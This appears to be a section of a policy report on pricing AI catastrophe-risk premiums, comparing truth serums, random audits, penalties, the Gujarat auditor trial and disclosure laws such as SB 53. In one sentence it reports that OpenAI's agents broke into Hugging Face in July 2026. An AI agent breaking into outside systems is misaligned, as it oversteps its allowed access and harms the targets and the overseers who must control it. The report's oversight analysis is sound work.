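The geometric mean makes sense if each expert is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. That assumption is doubtful when the two camps disagree about how the world works. The geometric mean also rewards underreporting, since one very low answer cuts the premium by a third and a single zero reduces it to zero.

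The agency could do harm by charging too little or too much. If the true risk is 3% and it charges $300 million, developers pay a hundredth of what they should and have far too little reason to be careful. If the true risk is 0.03% and it charges the mean, developers pay 46 times too much and may stop training models that would have done far more good than harm.

The two camps' estimates may call for different kinds of policy. A 3% yearly risk adds up to about 14% over five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally trigger mandatory safety measures. The government should perhaps forbid the training run if the pessimists are right and charge $300 million if the optimists are right, so a premium of $13.8 billion suits neither case.

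Clancy faced a similar problem when he asked whether faster scientific progress is worth the added risk from engineered viruses. He calculated that the tournament's experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. Faster science could do more harm than good for anyone who values the distant future highly enough, but that threshold is far higher under the superforecasters' forecasts than under the experts'. He leaned towards the superforecasters, but reported results for each set of forecasts rather than averaging them, which would have hidden the choice.

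An agency could do the same by publishing its own starting probability and using the survey only for evidence to update it. If it started at 0.3% and received an alarm that was 3.5 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, it would raise its estimate to about 1% and the premium from $3 billion to about $10 billion. Developers could challenge the 0.3%, and the agency would have to defend it as its own judgement.

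## Self-reporting with random audits and penalties

An agency that publishes its own starting probability needs only evidence from developers, which it can check. It could ask each company whether a test raised an alarm, how many intrusions it found, or whether its safety filters ran all year. Inspectors would compare a random share of the answers with company records, and the agency would punish any company that had lied.

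### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer saves S by giving a false answer. The agency audits a share a of all answers, an audit exposes a false one with probability d, and the penalty is F. On average, a lie earns the developer

S − adF

so honesty pays better whenever adF is larger than S. If the lie saves $100 million, the agency audits 10% of answers and auditors detect half the lies they examine, the penalty must exceed

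$100 million / (0.10 × 0.50) = $2 billion

For a lie that saves $1 billion, the penalty must exceed $20 billion, which many developers could not pay. But if the auditors make no mistakes, an honest developer never pays anything. When the agency scaled up the peer prediction payments to offset the same $1 billion, an honest developer with a quiet test had a 24% chance of losing $9.5 billion. The required penalty also doesn't depend on what other developers report, so a developer that lies is no safer when its rivals tell the same lie.

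Having few developers makes audits easier, though it causes serious problems for truth serums. If six developers each report 50 facts a year, a 10% audit requires only 30 inspections. The agency could probably afford to inspect all 300 answers, and the penalty for a lie worth $100 million to a developer would then only have to exceed $200 million.

Each yearly audit could also cover the previous five years of answers, which would give auditors five chances to detect a lie instead of one. With the original probabilities of 10% and 50%, the chance of exposure would rise from 5% to about 23%, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $440 million.

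Large penalties become dangerous if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly find a lie in 5% of audits of honest answers. The penalty then has to be about $2.2 billion, and an honest developer loses an average of about $11 million per answer. The agency would need an appeals process, or a penalty that does less damage when imposed by mistake.

The agency could also punish liars without collecting money. Trout would already bar a developer that skipped the survey from training a new frontier model, and the agency could do the same to one that gave false answers. If a few months' delay costs the company $2 billion, the delay deters lying as much as a fine of that size would, even if the company has no cash to pay a fine.

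### A lower charge for owning up

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the standard economic case for self-reporting in their 1994 paper, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They argue that a regulator can reduce the penalty for offenders who report themselves and still deter offenses just as well.

In the example above, a developer that hides a failed safety filter has a 5% chance of paying $2 billion, so hiding it costs $100 million on average. If the agency charges slightly less than $100 million for a failure the developer reports itself, the developer will report it. A failed filter still costs the developer almost as much as before, so it has nearly as much reason to keep its filters running.

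The agency saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Suppose 30 of 100 filters fail during the year. Without self-reporting, auditing 10% of them takes ten inspections. If the owners of the 30 failed filters report them, the agency inspects only seven of the other 70. The owners also pay a known, moderate sum instead of risking a ruinous one, which helps if they could not have paid the $2 billion.

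In an insurance scheme, honestly reporting a problem raises the premium, so the agency has to keep the increase below the expected penalty for hiding it.

The argument works only if the developer knows about the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to discover some of their 2026 incidents. If the agency punishes only deliberate lies, a developer can avoid both the higher premium and the penalty by not looking for problems. To prevent this, the agency would also have to penalise developers for problems they should have found. It would then need a standard for how thoroughly a developer must search.

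### Checking answers or comparing them

An agency could audit some answers and use a truth serum for the rest, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this can work less well than audits alone.

Their main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants regrade a few. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and grammar. Everyone sees the same superficial features, so students who grade on those can agree perfectly without reading the essays carefully.

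The teacher rewards students for matching the assistant's mark on the essays that the assistants check. For unchecked essays, the teacher can either use peer prediction or give every student the same reward. Gao and colleagues show that with the flat reward, careful and honest grading can be each student's best choice whatever the others do. With peer prediction, the teacher needs at least as many checks to achieve a weaker result, that the honest equilibrium rewards every student more than any other equilibrium does.

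In the earlier example with two developers, suppose that when the agency checks an answer, a developer that runs its test and reports honestly earns $100,000 more on average than one that always says "no alarm". Running the test costs $1,000. If the agency pays a flat fee for unchecked answers, it has to check only slightly more than 1% of all answers to make the test worthwhile.

Suppose the agency scores unchecked answers by peer prediction and the other developer always reports "no alarm". Honest reporting then costs a developer $29,000 whenever its test raises an alarm, or about $8,700 on average. The agency has to check about 9% of answers to make honesty worthwhile. The peer prediction payments weaken the audits' incentive to be honest, because they reward developers when they both report "no alarm".

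The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The checks are unbiased, though they may contain errors, and anyone certain of a check would find careful work worthwhile.
- The graders have no outside stake in their answers. A developer saves on its premium by reporting no alarm, which makes silence more attractive with or without peer prediction. The result probably still holds, but the theorem doesn't prove it.
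- The teacher doesn't care how much the rewards cost, because they are marks or points. An agency would be paying real money.
- The peer prediction rule works for any group of three or more and doesn't require the designer to know how common each answer is. This leaves out Trout's choice, the Bayesian truth serum, because Prelec's proof needs an infinite number of respondents. It also leaves out the rule in the two-developer example, although the same logic applies.

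Gao and colleagues also prove that without checks, no rule of this kind can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium when respondents share other information. AI developers share a lot of information, such as public benchmark scores, and could use it to give matching answers.

Gao and colleagues report that the method with flat payments worked well over three years in a large class. But *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) argues that peer prediction can save a lot of money where checking is expensive. It proposes a scale on which a peer prediction rule scores 1 if it does as well as checking every answer, and 0 if it does no better than paying people at random. A company that needs thousands of images labelled may well prefer to compare cheap workers' answers with one another rather than hire an expert. But the cost of an inspector hardly matters when one false answer can save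 a developer $100 million.

Audits can also support rewards for forecasts, because a proper scoring rule still works when the agency scores only a random share of the answers. Lehmann gives the example of asking experts whether ten studies will replicate when only one may be repeated. An agency could ask each developer for the probability that an inspection would find a fault in each of its safeguards, inspect one safeguard in ten, and multiply the payments by ten. It would have to choose the safeguards without looking at the forecasts, because if it inspected mainly those that a developer rated as risky, the developer could avoid inspections by giving low numbers.

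### The trial in Gujarat

Audits also fail if the auditor lies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

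An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, at an average of about $480 for an audit that should have cost about $800 at a typical factory. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. In about half of them, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

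1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust. When the colleges measured the same factories, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. As with LIBOR, dishonest reports clustered where they would bring the most benefit and raise the least suspicion.

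Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories covered by the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst plants polluted water less. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, perhaps because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

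Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The regulator's power to act on the reports probably mattered too. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. It was also closely involved in the experiment from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

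This is better evidence for a scheme like Trout's than any truth-serum study offers, because the respondents were businesses with real money at stake and the experiment measured the effect on pollution itself. Checking an AI developer would be harder. Two evaluators are more likely to disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its users than two laboratories following the same procedure are to disagree about soot levels. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, far more than the number of organisations that can currently evaluate a frontier model.

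### Disclosure laws and their penalties

Some governments already require developers to report on their own risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes three duties that resemble the alternative to Trout's survey:

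- Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.
- Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential.
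- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. An early version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, other late changes added the exemption for good faith, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

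OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. An agency setting premiums would want to know about near misses long before anyone was hurt.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

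The European Union can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

The table compares these penalties with the earlier condition, assuming again that a liar has a 5% chance of exposure.

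| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest saving it can offset |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $50,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | $150,000 |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $75 million |
| Needed to deter a $100 million lie | $2 billion | $100 million |

The California figure comes from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), which also shows that only the state's Attorney General can sue. Even if California caught every liar, a $1 million penalty could not deter a lie worth $100 million. The European fine would reach $2 billion for a company with a turnover of about $67 billion.

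The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because none of them charges developers a premium. Today a company might lie to avoid embarrassment or tighter regulation, and being caught could cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits than the fine. But a government that introduced risk-based premiums would give developers a much stronger incentive to lie, and it could not rely on the American penalties to deter them.

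As of October 2026, no government appears to have announced a fine under SB 53 or Article 101. The European Commission gained the power to issue fines under Article 101 only that August, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will enforce the law.

### What an inspector cannot find

An inspector can search a company's logs for unreported test results, but the logs don't show whether the company believed its own reported estimate of a 1% risk of catastrophe. An internal email in which staff estimated the risk at 3% would be good evidence of a lie, but companies that expected inspectors would soon stop writing such emails.

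The exemption in SB 53 makes estimates even harder to challenge, because a prosecutor has to show that a statement was insincere or unreasonable. When informed people with nothing to gain disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred, a company can defend almost any low figure as reasonable. The formula's d is then close to zero, and no affordable penalty is large enough to compensate.

An agency could therefore collect facts from the developers and probabilities from other people:

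1. Each developer answers a standard list of factual questions about its tests, incidents, security and training plans.
2. Inspectors check a random share of the answers. A second team repeats some of their checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.
3. Independent respondents receive a confidential summary of the facts and estimate each developer's risk. The agency pays them by reciprocal scoring, and scores their forecasts of near misses against what inspectors later confirm.
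4. The agency combines their estimates with its own published starting probability and sets the premium. The developer's own estimate carries no weight.

This design uses a truth serum, or something close to one, only on people who don't pay the premium. The developers' private knowledge still affects the price through the facts they report, so a careful developer can get a lower premium than a reckless one. This would not be possible with an industry-wide question about compute.

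The main drawback is that inspectors would see the evidence that Trout wanted developers to keep private. SB 53 offers a partial model, because it lets only officials with a specific need to know see reports on internal use and exempts those reports from public-records requests. A leak could still reveal a weakness before the company had fixed it.

A standard list also misses dangers that nobody thought to ask about. The agency could add a duty to report anything else that would change a reasonable expert's estimate, but developers would dispute what counts. Whistleblower rewards would be most useful for dangers that aren't on the list.

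### Who should choose the auditor

American lawmakers increasingly favour private auditors, and most of their proposals let the developer choose its own. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed auditor called an independent verification organisation. Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster. The government would withdraw the licences of auditors that were too lenient.

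Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects this to repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities shopped around for the most generous rating. He also doubts that licensing can solve the problem, because a government able to tell good AI audits from bad ones would have much less need for private auditors.

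California has since adopted a version of the model. In September 2026, its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary licence for verification organisations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not have financial or other interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. The laws don't require audits, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, so developers have a reason to look for a lenient one. Gujarat's old system also had strict rules for auditors, but they did little good while factories chose and paid their own auditors.

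Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer that overlooks a danger must pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to be strict. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were losing money on buildings with faulty wiring.

This should work well for ordinary accidents, but Weil accepts that it fails for extreme catastrophes, because the loss would bankrupt the insurer too. An insurer with $20 billion at stake has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion. Weil would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

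The arrangement in Gujarat seems a better starting point for losses that only the government can cover. The government would assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have someone else repeat part of their work. No developer could then reward a lenient auditor with more audits. But random assignment would do little to prevent leniency if only two or three organisations could do the audits and each hoped to get other work from the developers. The government might have to pay universities and new firms for several years to learn how to evaluate frontier models before it had enough auditors to choose from.
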